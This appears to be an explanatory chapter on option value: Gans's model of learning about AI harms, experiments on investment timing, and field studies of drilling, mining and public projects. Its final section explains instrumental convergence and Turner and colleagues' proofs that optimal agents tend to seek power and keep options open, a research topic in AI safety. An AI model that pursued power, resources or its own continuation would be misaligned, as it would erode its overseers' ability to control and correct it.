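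Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people can discover harm from AI only by using it, and that more use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without adoption. The table shows how learning affects early adoption. In it, an optimist is a regulator who would adopt even without learning.

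| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through adoption | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4, with no discounting. A regulator who cannot learn anything should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If she learns by adopting it and can reverse the decision, she should try it up to a probability of 40 per cent. If she learns by adopting it but cannot reverse the decision, the limit is about 29 per cent, and even then she should adopt only partly. At a 20 per cent probability of harm, she should adopt fully if she expects to learn nothing, but only about two thirds of the way if adoption is irreversible and teaches her something.

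The version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025), keeps the conclusion that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption may be reversible. Measures that reduce the damage make a trial less harmful, but they also make its findings less valuable. When adoption is reversible, they weaken the argument for adopting early in order to learn.

Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave the study of experiments in a few sectors to future work. Gans replies that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people respond. A test might show that students can cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools and students will adapt over several years. A delay would therefore help regulators learn whether students can cheat,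 but would teach them little about how people will adapt.

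## Laboratory experiments on whether people wait

Economists did not work out the investment threshold until late in the twentieth century, and few managers could derive it. Managers might still learn from their mistakes to wait about long enough. Data on firms are a poor test of this because outsiders seldom know what a firm expected or what else it could have done. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs and the odds, so she can calculate the best decision and compare it with what people do.

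### Learning when to invest

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, turned McDonald and Siegel's problem into a computer game. They suspected that firms rarely use real options formulas because experienced managers come close to the right answer without them. In Santa Cruz, 69 undergraduates each played six practice periods and then 80 periods for money.

In each period, a student saw a cost C, drawn at random between 50 and 110, and a moving line that showed the value V of a project. V started at C and rose or fell by a fixed percentage five times a second, with a slight upward trend. She could click a button at any moment to invest and earn V − C points. But at every step there was a small chance that the opportunity would expire and leave her with nothing. Like an interest rate, this risk made a later payoff worth less than an equal one now. The best rule was to invest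 as soon as V reached (1 + w\*)C, where w\* is the premium over cost that the usual threshold formula gives.

Oprea and colleagues put each student in one of four treatments. In the Low treatment, V moved by 1.55 per cent at each step and the opportunity lasted about 29 seconds on average. The best premium was 0.18, so a student with a cost of 80 should have invested once V reached 94. In the High treatment, V moved by 3 per cent and the opportunity lasted about 67 seconds, which raised the best premium to 0.80 and the threshold to 144. Medium A had small moves and slow expiry, Medium B had large moves and quick expiry, and both had a best premium of about 0.5.

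In 56 per cent of periods the opportunity expired before the student invested, so nobody could observe the value she was waiting for. Averaging only the investments that students made would make them look too hasty, because the more patient a student's plan is, the more likely the opportunity is to expire first. Oprea and colleagues corrected for this with the product-limit estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before they die. For each premium, it uses only the periods in which the value got that high while the student was still waiting, and calculates the share of those periods in which she invested at that premium.

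Suppose V reaches 1.2 times cost in 100 periods and a student invests there in 50 of them. In 40 of the others, the opportunity expires before V reaches 1.4 times cost, and in the last 10, V reaches 1.4 and she invests. The average premium in the 60 investments she made is 0.23. Because she invested every time she passed up 1.2 and V reached 1.4, the estimator assigns an intended premium of 0.4 to the 40 expired periods as well. Half of her intended premiums are then 0.2 and half are 0.4, for an average of 0.30.

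| Treatment | Best premium | Visible investments only | Corrected average | Corrected, periods 1–20 | Corrected, periods 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium A | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Medium B | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Students in the Low treatment invested at about the right time. In the other three treatments, more than 80 per cent of the estimated premiums were below the best one. Students waited longer in the treatments where waiting was worth more, but not by enough. Larger moves in V should have raised the premium by 0.32 on average but raised it by 0.22. Slower expiry should have raised it by 0.31 but raised it by 0.20.

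In the last 20 periods of Medium A, participants invested at 1.37 times cost, compared with an optimum of 1.49. That is 92 per cent of the optimal value, but their premium over cost was only about three quarters of the optimal premium. They had closed a little under half of the initial gap in premiums.

In the High treatment, the final average almost exactly matches the best premium, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The standard deviation of the students' individual averages rose from 0.21 in the first block to 0.82 in the last, so some were waiting far too long while others still invested early. The expected payoff is also nearly flat above the best premium, so students lost little by waiting too long.

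Students could watch the line after they had invested, so they saw what they would have gained by waiting longer. Oprea and colleagues found that students tended to raise their premium after investing earlier than was best in hindsight, and to lower it after losing an opportunity. Lost opportunities had a larger effect per point forgone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, learners who reacted more strongly to lost opportunities settled near the best premium in all four treatments, while those who reacted equally to both kinds of mistake ended up further from it in every treatment except Low. This is probably because there is nearly always a better moment in hindsight than the one a person chose, so someone who gave both regrets equal weight would learn to wait too long.

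### Responding to information and paying for it

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, had students choose a portfolio first and an investment later. Students who expected more information before the second choice took a more flexible position in the first, as Henry's theory predicts. In another article that year, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) added that the effect is compatible with people who do not maximise expected utility. The experiment strongly supports the direction of the effect, but it only compares more information with less, so students could have kept too little flexibility in both cases and still invested too early.

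Yavas and Sirmans (2005), in *Real Options: Experimental Evidence*, found that most subjects invested too early. But when subjects had to bid against each other for the right to invest, their bids generally reflected the value of being able to wait, and rose when future cash flows became more uncertain. Competition can raise bids even if bidders don't understand that value, so the size of the bids alone is weak evidence that they do. Their response to uncertainty is stronger evidence, and it suggests that people may recognise the value of an option when they buy it but then fail to use it well.

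Morreale, Mittone and colleagues (2020) review this work in their paper *To Wait or Not to Wait?* They report that Yavas and Sirmans's sample was 114 students, and that participants in an experiment by Miller and Shapira priced options below their theoretical value.

In their own experiment, 185 students in Trento had to pay if they wanted the option to wait. Each student first earned 100 currency units, worth 10 euros, by moving sliders on a screen. Students then chose between investing all 100 units immediately in a project with an even chance of success and trying to buy the right to decide after learning the outcome. To buy it, they named the most they would pay, up to 30 units. The price was 20 units, which they did not know, and those who offered at least that much paid 20 and got the option. In the low-value version, the project returned 162 units if it succeeded and 65 if it failed.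 In the high-value version, it returned 198 or 54. The outcome came after either 20 or 60 minutes in the laboratory.

| Version | Students | Invested at once by choice | Bid too little for the option | Obtained the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, 20 minutes | 44 | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Low value, 60 minutes | 45 | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| High value, 20 minutes | 48 | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| High value, 60 minutes | 48 | 21% | 35% | 44% |

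Morreale and colleagues overstate the students' error when they conclude that about 60 per cent departed from fully rational behaviour because a risk-neutral investor should always have bought the option. Their benchmark discounts the project's returns by 10 per cent a year over one or two imaginary years, but the students collected their money at the end of the session. Without the discount, the low-value project earns 13.5 units on average if the student invests at once and 11 if she waits and pays 20 for the option, so a student who cared only about expected cash was right to refuse that price. In the high-value version, waiting still earns more, 29 units against 26. The students' greater interest in the high-value option therefore makes sense with or without the discount.

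The effect of the real delay is harder to explain that way. Whichever plan they chose, students learned the outcome only after the 20 or 60 minutes, yet 47 per cent obtained the option in the short sessions and 32 per cent in the long ones. This difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.051).

Murphy, Andraszewicz and Knaus (2016), in *Real options in the laboratory*, studied a longer chain of decisions. In two experiments, people chose how much of a limited budget to commit to a risky project and could revise their plans as uncertainty fell. They departed from the policy with the highest expected value in ways consistent with risk aversion and with treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Oprea and colleagues had concluded that risk aversion played at most a minor part in their own game. The tasks differ, so the two results need not conflict, but neither risk aversion nor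 distorted probabilities can be assumed to explain early investment in every setting.

### Rivals who may move first

Investing early may be right when a competitor can take the opportunity. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, adapted their investment game for 72 students, who played ten periods alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. In the groups, whoever invested first earned V minus her cost, and the other two earned nothing. Each student knew only her own cost, which was between 50 and 80. Until the period ended, she did not know when her rivals had tried to invest.

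In the first ten periods, students playing alone invested at a median value of about 80 under one set of odds and 87 under another. At an average cost of 65, the best thresholds were about 98 and 117, so they again invested too early. In groups of three, the median fell to about 66 or 67 under both sets of odds. Theory predicts that the median will fall and be the same under both sets, because the risk of losing the race removes most of the value of waiting. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time.

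The students seem to have used a simpler rule than the equilibrium one. In theory, an investor should accept a markup over cost that shrinks by about one point for every three-point rise in her cost. Many students instead appear to have added a roughly constant number of points to their cost. Simulations showed that this would lose them less than a cent a period.

Experience did not improve this rule. Students began with markups of about 7 or 8 points, close to 7.5, the best constant markup against the choices others actually made. They then cut their markups steadily. Anderson and colleagues' estimates imply markups of about 4.4 points by the last competitive period under one set of odds and 2.7 under the other. Students who had just lost a race could see the value at which the winner moved, which may have taught them to move too early. When students played alone, by contrast, practice made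 them more patient.

### Paying to keep doors open

People can also give up too much to keep options open. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, designed a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a random amount, and a click on another door moved the player there but paid nothing. In one version the doors stayed open. In the other, a door shrank each time the player clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks, though a single click on it before then restored it to full size.

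In the first of four experiments, 157 people had 100 clicks each. A click in any of the three rooms paid 3 cents on average, so the best plan was to pick one room and stay there. When the doors stayed open, people switched rooms 7.5 times on average, which cost them 8 per cent of their possible earnings. When the doors could vanish, they switched 16.7 times and lost 14 per cent.

Some of this switching was reasonable, because the players did not know that the rooms were equally good and could not check a room once its door had closed for good. Shin and Ariely therefore told some of the 105 people in their second experiment that the rooms' averages were identical, and let others practise first. Both groups switched less than people with no prior information, but vanishing doors still increased their switching. For a player who knows the averages and wants only to earn as much as possible,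 keeping a second room available has no quasi-option value, because nothing she could learn there would raise her expected earnings.

In a third experiment, with 86 people, some participants paid an extra 3 cents per switch, and vanishing doors still had a large effect. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching. But they list an average payoff of 10 cents a click for that experiment, which would mean the charge added less than a third to that cost.

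In the fourth experiment, Shin and Ariely let some of the 91 participants bring back a vanished door for 0, 6 or 30 cents. A player who can restore doors for free loses no flexibility when one disappears, so she should behave as if the doors were permanent. But participants with free restoration switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for those with permanent doors and 12.8 for those whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely infer that people dislike losing an option more than they value the choices it allows.

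Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, reproduced the basic effect with 63 students and three imaginary casinos. In a casino whose machines supposedly paid a steady average, the threat of closure raised switching from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect when students believed that machines paid less the longer one played them, which makes keeping alternatives sensible. But it had some effect even when they believed that staying would improve the payoffs.

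Neth and colleagues also argue that the original rooms were too alike for people to tell apart. They cite a 2009 nine-option study by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, in which people gave up inferior options more readily when the differences were easier to see. Navarro and co-authors (2018) later ran two experiments in which payoffs were either stable or changed over time. A standard learning model described people's choices very well in an ordinary task with changing payoffs, but not when neglected options could vanish. The effect therefore seems real, though its size depends on how hard the options are to compare and what people expect to happen to them.

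Shin and Ariely's players overvalued options, while most investors in the other experiments undervalued them. A dislike of losing opportunities could help explain both errors. In the door game, players could keep a door from disappearing by clicking on it. In the game of Oprea and colleagues, students could avoid losing a profitable investment only by making it. Someone with this dislike would therefore visit too many rooms and also invest too soon. This explanation is a conjecture, and it can't be complete, because many of Morreale and colleagues' students passed up an option although no investment was about to expire.

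### Students, stated odds and small stakes

Most of these subjects were students. Morreale and colleagues cite several studies in which students and other people behaved similarly in economic experiments, so it is reasonable to look for a common error in a student sample. Such a sample is weaker evidence of whether people who have spent years investing in one industry would make the same error.

Oprea and colleagues explained the odds to their students and wrote them on a whiteboard. The students still could not have calculated the threshold, so their progress shows that people can approach it by trial and error. A firm has to estimate the volatility of a project's value, and often the value itself. It also rarely gets as much practice as the students, who faced 80 similar decisions in two hours.

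The sums were also small. Even in the High treatment, students earned an average of about $27 over 80 periods, or about 34 cents a decision. A player in Shin and Ariely's first experiment could expect to earn only about $3 from the whole game, so giving up 14 per cent of that cost her about 40 cents. With more at stake, people might think harder, but they might also become more afraid of losing a good investment.

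The feedback in the investment game also differed from what a firm receives. A student earned the project's value at the moment she invested, as if she had sold it at once, so if the value rose later, she could see that she should have waited. A firm that builds a factory usually keeps it. Building early then looks like a good decision if prices rise, and looks like a mistake only if they fall. After a few years of rising prices, the firm's managers could therefore learn to invest sooner, even if waiting was the better policy.

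## Evidence from firms and public projects

Much of the best evidence on option value comes from oil, gas and gold, because market prices show roughly what people expected and public records list individual wells and mines. In most other industries, outsiders seldom know what a firm expected or what else it could have done.

### Oil wells in Texas

Ryan Kellogg's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014) studies oil drilling. Kellogg chose wells that firms drill late in a field's life to reach small pools that older wells missed. Almost all the cost of these wells is sunk, because firms can't recover the crew's wages or the steel and cement in the hole. About half the oil comes out within 18 months, so a firm needs to forecast prices only a short way ahead. Kellogg kept only fields with a single operator, where no rival could take the oil first. In the 2010 working paper, these choices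 left 1,150 of the 23,279 oil wells that firms drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003.

He inferred the volatility that firms expected from the prices of options on oil futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for oil delivered later. These options are worth more when traders expect larger price swings. The standard formula for an option's value uses the futures price, the price set in the option, the time left, the interest rate and the expected volatility. All of these except expected volatility can be looked up, so it can be calculated from the option's price. For example, ignoring interest, a one-year option to buy oil at its current futures price of $20 is worth about $1.59 at a volatility of 20 per cent and $2.38 at 30 per cent. If it sells for $2.38, traders seem to expect a volatility of 30 per cent, which economists call the implied volatility.

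Options on oil for delivery in 18 months rarely traded, so Kellogg started from options with two to six months left and adjusted for the smaller fluctuations in prices for distant delivery. In his online appendix, he checks the one-month figures and finds that implied volatility averaged 30.8 per cent, while the volatility that followed averaged 31.1 per cent.

An extra dollar on the expected price of a barrel of oil made firms about 4 per cent more likely to drill a given well, while an extra percentage point of expected price volatility made them about 3 per cent less likely. Most of the volatility effect comes from the years after the 1998 oil price crash. By early 2000 the price had more than recovered, but expected volatility was still high and drilling had returned to only about two thirds of its earlier level.

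To test whether firms responded by the right amount, Kellogg modelled a firm that decides each month whether to drill or wait. One parameter equals 0 if firms ignore changes in expected volatility and 1 if they respond as much as they should. His main estimate was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.06. The table shows how this estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Estimated response (0 = none, 1 = optimal) |
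|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.04 |
| Discount rate of 10.5% instead of 12.5% | 0.89 |
| Discount rate of 14.5% | 1.15 |
| Firms expect volatility to drift back to normal | 1.30 |
| Firms judge volatility by the past year's prices | 0.29 |
| Firms forecast volatility with a statistical model of past prices | 0.55 |
| Something else also reduced drilling from July 1998 | 1.06, or 0.42 with almost as good a fit |

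Volatility measured from past prices explains drilling less well than volatility implied by option prices, so firms seem to have shared traders' expectations. Kellogg suggests that some earlier researchers found little effect of volatility because they measured it from past prices.

The last row is a more serious problem. If drilling fell in 1998 for a reason unrelated to volatility, the firms' response to volatility may have been less than half the optimal one. Kellogg considered two such reasons, less productive wells and a shortage of staff. New wells did not become noticeably less productive, but output varied too much to rule out a decline. A staff shortage is unlikely, because Texas had more petroleum engineers and geologists by 2001 than in 1998. In the working paper, he did not examine whether banks had become less willing to lend to small drillers after the crash. The evidence that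 volatility discourages drilling is fairly good, but the close match with the optimal response depends heavily on the 1998 episode.

Kellogg also gives an example of what a firm can lose by ignoring volatility. A well costs $412,585 and should produce 17,000 barrels, which the firm expects to sell for $30 each. Its NPV is about $97,000. A firm that assumed volatility of 12.3 per cent, roughly the level in 1993, would drill at once. If expected volatility is really 34 per cent, the firm should wait, because the right to drill is worth $148,000, 52 per cent more than the NPV. This is an extreme case, since expected volatility averaged 19.4 per cent over the whole period.

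### Gas wells drilled too early

Kellogg's working paper tests whether firms became more patient when volatility rose, but not whether they were patient enough to begin with. He could not see how much oil a firm expected from each site. If every firm had drilled at, say, 70 per cent of the correct threshold, his model would have fitted the data equally well with lower estimates of the expected oil.

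*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2017) has enough data on costs and output to estimate the threshold itself. It covers 819 opportunities to drill additional gas wells in an Oklahoma shale field between 2005 and 2015, of which firms used 306. Firms typically drilled when a well's NPV was $1.25 million, although holding on to the option would have been worth $2.60 million. They gave up about 52 per cent of the option's value, which matches the figure in Kellogg's example only by coincidence. With other plausible inputs, the loss was between 32.5 and 76.2 per cent. Firms waited 22 months on average before drilling, though they could have waited about 20 years.

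The same firms became 28.5 per cent less likely to drill when the volatility of gas prices rose by one standard deviation. Like most of the students in the investment game, they adjusted in the right direction but invested too early.

The firms may have had better reasons than the students. The benchmark ignores neighbouring firms, but a firm became about 30 per cent more likely to drill for each adjacent site that a competitor drilled. If a competitor's decision to drill suggested that the rock was promising, the firm's own site was probably worth more than the estimate based on its earlier well, and drilling then was less of a mistake. Managers may instead have wanted to convince shareholders that their sites were as good as the competitor's, in which case the loss was real. The version published in 2020 concludes that competitors' drilling matters as much as volatility in explaining when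 firms drill, and that the information it reveals is an important reason for this.

### Waiting for the neighbours

A firm that can learn from its neighbours' wells also has a reason to let them drill first. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* (Décaire and Wittry, 2021) tested this on 8,725 drilling options that 442 firms held in Oklahoma and Louisiana between 2005 and 2020. The average investment was $4.23 million (Décaire and Wittry, 2022, *Learning and Investment*).

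Surveyors divided both states into squares one mile wide. Once a firm has a working well on a square, it can drill more there for as long as that well produces, usually 20 to 40 years. Oil and gas hardly move through shale, so a neighbour cannot drain them from the next square. The firm therefore has little reason to hurry to drill before its neighbours do. Their wells matter to it mainly as a source of information.

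Firms waited longer to drill when other firms held more undrilled options within three miles. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of those options made a firm 13 per cent less likely to drill at any given time. An increase of one standard deviation in expected volatility made it 11.5 per cent less likely.

Poor rock could also explain this pattern, because everybody would leave a bad area undrilled. Décaire and Wittry addressed this by using land grants from the 1800s and early 1900s. Where the government divided an area among many settlers, land is still more fragmented today. A modern firm there must negotiate with more owners and is less likely to obtain all the neighbouring squares before its competitors do. The number of settlers should have little to do with the quality of shale far below their farms, but it predicts how many options other firms now hold nearby. Using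 only the differences in nearby options that came from these grants, Décaire and Wittry still found that firms waited for their neighbours.

Firms with neighbours to learn from waited 9.5 months longer on average than firms without any. Their wells were 8.3 per cent more valuable, but the delay cost 7.4 per cent, so they gained only about 0.3 per cent overall (1.083 × 0.926 ≈ 1.003). This is what one might expect when each firm hopes that another will drill first, because information then arrives slowly and the delay offsets most of its value.

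As option theory predicts, firms waited less for their neighbours when their own cost of capital was high or when they already had good news about the area. But waiting that is sensible for each firm can still slow the whole industry. In regions where ownership of the options was one standard deviation more scattered, firms drilled 19 per cent fewer of the available wells. Fujii and Ishikawa's two firms similarly lost by waiting for each other.

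### Gold mines and land prices

Mining companies also have to decide when to close a mine. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They searched company statements and news reports to find out why each mine closed, so they could exclude those that had flooded, run out of ore or closed because of a strike. They found 86 closures that companies attributed to a low gold price and ten reopenings for economic reasons.

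Mines were more likely to be open when the gold price was high and their costs were low, as almost any theory would predict. But at the same gold price, mines also tended to stay as they were, whether open or closed, which is the hysteresis that Dixit's model predicts. Moel and Tufano also found that the volatility of the gold price affected decisions to open and close mines. Volatility would not affect a manager who just recalculated the mine's NPV each year, so this finding is better evidence for option value than the effects of price and cost.

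The version published in 2002 concludes that the real options model describes these decisions well but leaves out some of what influences managers. The 1999 draft reports that a company's decision to close a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were. Moel and Tufano suspect this reflects how companies divide up their capital. Kellogg thinks their evidence on volatility is weak, possibly because they measured it from past prices. The data also cannot separate option value from stubbornness because, as Moel and Tufano point out, one can treat any reluctance to close as a cost of closing.

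Land prices provide a different kind of test, because a buyer of undeveloped land also buys the right to choose when to build. Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, found that including this right in a model helped to predict land prices, and that buyers paid an average premium of 6 per cent for it. The implied volatility of commercial properties was 18 to 28 per cent a year, close to the 20 or 30 per cent that Pindyck thought conservative for many projects. The premium shows that buyers value being able to wait, but it does not show that they wait long enough, since Yavas and Sirmans's subjects bid sensibly for an option and still used it too early.

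### Other effects of uncertainty

Outside these industries, it is much harder to tell whether firms are waiting for information. Uncertainty usually rises in bad times, such as recessions, when customers buy less, banks lend less and investors demand a higher return for taking risks. Each of these would reduce investment even if firms could reverse it at no cost. Uncertainty can also speed up some investments, such as projects that take a long time to build, so a weak overall effect would not show that firms ignore option value.

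Kellogg cites a survey study by Luigi Guiso and Giuseppe Parigi, which found that Italian firms invested relatively little when their managers were especially unsure of future demand. These firms may have been waiting for more information, but they may also have invested less because firms with unpredictable customers can find it harder to borrow.

Stein and Stone (2013) try to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of bad news by comparing firms that respond differently to the same price. Expensive oil hurts airlines and helps refiners, but volatile oil prices make the future less certain for both. Retailers are not very sensitive to either. If airlines and refiners both cut investment relative to retailers when oil becomes more volatile, the oil price itself is unlikely to be the cause, because a change in price would help one and harm the other. Other explanations remain possible.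 For example, investors may demand a higher return from both airlines and refiners when oil is volatile, which would also discourage investment.

Implied volatility has the same problem. According to *Uncertainty and investment*, a study of American oil rigs, implied volatility includes a risk premium and so differs from the volatility traders expect. It can rise because traders have become more anxious to insure themselves, even if they don't expect larger price swings.

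In *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (2007), Nicholas Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen examined how strongly British manufacturers' investment responds to changes in demand, rather than whether uncertain firms invest less. If investment is partly irreversible, a firm facing more uncertainty should respond less to both rises and falls in demand, because it is slower to buy equipment and to sell it. They found that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response. This tests caution more directly, since a general shortage of money would reduce investment without necessarily making firms slower to cut it. However, a firm that cannot borrow would also respond weakly to a rise in demand, so credit could still explain part of the result.

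The finding implies that a tax cut may stimulate less investment in a crisis, when governments need it most, because firms are waiting to see what happens.

### Estimates for public projects

Public agencies have less price data than oil companies, since no market sets a price for what a forest might turn out to be worth. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide to appraising environmental policies and projects, recommends comparing acting now with waiting to learn more. Like Fisher and Hanemann, it warns against adding quasi-option value to the other benefits of preservation.

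The OECD also considers the size of quasi-option value less important than whether the possibility of learning changes the decision. This is sensible, because the effect on the decision depends on how close the alternatives are as well as on the size of the option value. But an agency still needs some idea of the size to know whether a full analysis is worth doing, and the OECD found only a few estimates.

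In a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, Erwin Bulte and co-authors found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But the effect was considerably smaller than that of more ordinary factors, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world and how quickly their value will rise as forest grows scarcer. A 1996 study was consistent with this. Fisher and Hanemann's wild corn example had suggested a larger role for quasi-option value, but they had invented several of the numbers.

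Jay Corrigan and co-authors surveyed residents about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They compared what people would pay for an improvement now with what they would pay if they could put off the decision for a year and learn more. People should offer less when they have to commit now, because giving up the chance to learn is a cost. Corrigan and co-authors put this cost at more than 75 per cent of the average amount people were willing to pay. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the sample had only 158 people and the payment was hypothetical.

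In a 2010 survey about a coastal wetland in Sardinia, respondents who heard that scientists might learn more about the site placed a higher value on plans that avoided irreversible steps in the meantime. The survey shows that members of the public can see the point of waiting for information, but it did not measure quasi-option value, which is how much the information would improve a government's decision.

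The Costa Rican researchers estimated the value of better decisions about land, whereas the Iowa researchers estimated what individuals wanted in return for committing early. Because the two figures measure different things and the results are few, they do not establish that quasi-option value is usually small for forests or large for lakes.

*The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill Option Value and the Offshore Drilling* (2012), an advocacy paper, accused the US government of ignoring option value when leasing offshore drilling rights, and claimed that the public could lose hundreds of billions of dollars. It argued that waiting was especially valuable for deepwater drilling, because the techniques were newer and people knew less about the risks. It also warned that the government might face a legal challenge.

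A federal appeals court considered such a challenge in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). The judges accepted that delay can have economic value because people learn more about drilling and its risks over time. They still upheld the government's leasing plan, which discussed this value without estimating it, because they did not think the methods for estimating it were well enough established to be mandatory.

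### Why few organisations calculate option value

Most companies do not calculate option value. John Graham and Campbell Harvey surveyed 392 finance chiefs for a study published in 2001. About three quarters said they always or almost always used net present value, and just over a quarter said the same of real options. Stanley Block's 2007 survey of large American companies found that only about 14 per cent used real options. Among the rest, the most common reason for not using the method was a lack of support from senior managers. Others considered it too complicated or thought it encouraged risky projects.

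These surveys are old, and they measure whether firms use a technique, not how long firms wait. Most of the drillers in Kellogg's study were small firms that probably never solved an equation for the best time to drill. He suggests they had developed rules of thumb that came close to the best timing, since getting it wrong could cost them a lot of money.

A high required rate of return is one such rule. Suppose a firm's cost of capital is 10 per cent, but it accepts only projects that return 20 per cent. A project that brings in a steady income for ever must then be worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel's formula gives the same threshold when volatility is 20 per cent and r and δ are both 4 per cent. The gas companies that Décaire, Gilje and Taillard studied tended to drill once a well's return reached about 18 per cent, which was evidently more than they needed to break even but still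 too little according to the model.

Requiring a 20 per cent return from every project works badly when projects differ. A firm should accept a return just above 10 per cent if it has to invest now or never, but it may need much more than 20 per cent if the project is very uncertain and easy to postpone. A firm that applies the same rate to everything will reject some good projects and start others too early. It also will not become more cautious when volatility rises unless its managers raise the required return.

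A formula is not always better than the rule, because it depends on numbers that most firms do not have. Oil companies can get expected volatility from the options market, but a company developing a new kind of product cannot. If its managers know only that volatility is between 20 and 30 per cent, the threshold in the earlier table could be from 2.00 to 2.76 times the cost. They may reasonably decide to spend their time on a better sales forecast instead.

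A public agency must also predict what people will learn, and when. It might delay clearing a forest so that biologists can survey the species there, but a later government might cancel the survey or ignore its results. The public would then lose a year's income from the land without getting a better-informed decision. To claim a quasi-option value for waiting, the agency has to estimate how likely it is that someone will do the research and officials will act on it.

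## Option value and the reachability-based measure of an agent's power

The valley's owner knows what she wants and is unsure only what the land will be worth. Researchers trying to predict the behavior of future artificial agents do not know what those agents will want. Some argue that this matters less than it seems, because agents with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. They call this idea instrumental convergence, and its best-known advocates are Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

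Nearly any agent might find it useful to keep its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their measure, POWER, is the best an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Its formula matches one half of the formula for quasi-option value. But an agent with nothing to learn can still prefer states with high POWER, even though its options then have no quasi-option value.

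### How POWER is defined

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process like the valley's, except that rewards belong to states and not to actions. For a reward function R, let V\*(s, R) be the largest discounted total that an agent can collect starting from state s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot choose where it already is. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average. If every later period pays x, the later rewards add up to xγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives x again.

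Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A final state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of ½. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one final state, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which is ⅔ on average. At a junction with three final states to choose from, POWER is ¾, and with n of them it is n/(n + 1).

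POWER does not depend on what the valley's owner wants. With random rewards attached to the states in the valley example, "developed" has a POWER of ½. Both wild states in which she knows the land's worth have a POWER of ⅔, although one is worth 14 to her and the other nothing, because in each she can keep the land wild or develop it.

The measure is closely connected to irreversibility. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent can therefore lose much POWER in a single step only if it cannot immediately undo that step.

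### The theorem on keeping options open

In their Proposition 6.9, Turner and colleagues compare two actions, a and a′, at a state s. Each policy produces a visit pattern, which records how often the agent would be in each state, counting later visits for less. Suppose the patterns available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. This means that by swapping some pairs of states one can turn every pattern after a′ into a pattern after a. Then:

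- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′ does, for most distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions at s, or an action with the same effect, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, again for most distributions.

Both results hold at every discount factor. If a also allows a pattern outside the copy that is uniquely best under some reward function, then swapping a and a′ in the results makes them both false for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

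"Most" here refers to all the versions of a distribution over reward functions that can be made by moving rewards among the states. The proposition means that for any starting distribution, even one that consists of a single function, at least as many versions favor a as favor the alternative. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, which this count does not take into account.

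For example, an agent at a fork can go left or right but cannot return. The left path leads through a corridor to a single final state, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent chooses one of three final states. Swapping the corridor with the junction, and the final state on the left with one of those on the right, produces the copy that the proposition requires.

Suppose the four final rewards all differ and the agent is so patient that only these rewards affect its choice. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the four states, and the highest reward is on the right in 18 of them. Going right is therefore optimal in 18 assignments and going left in 6, although the proposition guarantees only that right is optimal in at least as many assignments as left.

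The corridor matters because the copy has to match the original at every step. If left led straight to its final state, no swap would turn its pattern into one on the right. Turner and colleagues' Theorem 6.13 covers such cases for agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. For these agents, only where they end up matters, so right is again favored.

These results concern optimal policies in finite processes that the agent can fully observe, but real agents seldom behave optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to many other decision procedures.

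### Half of quasi-option value

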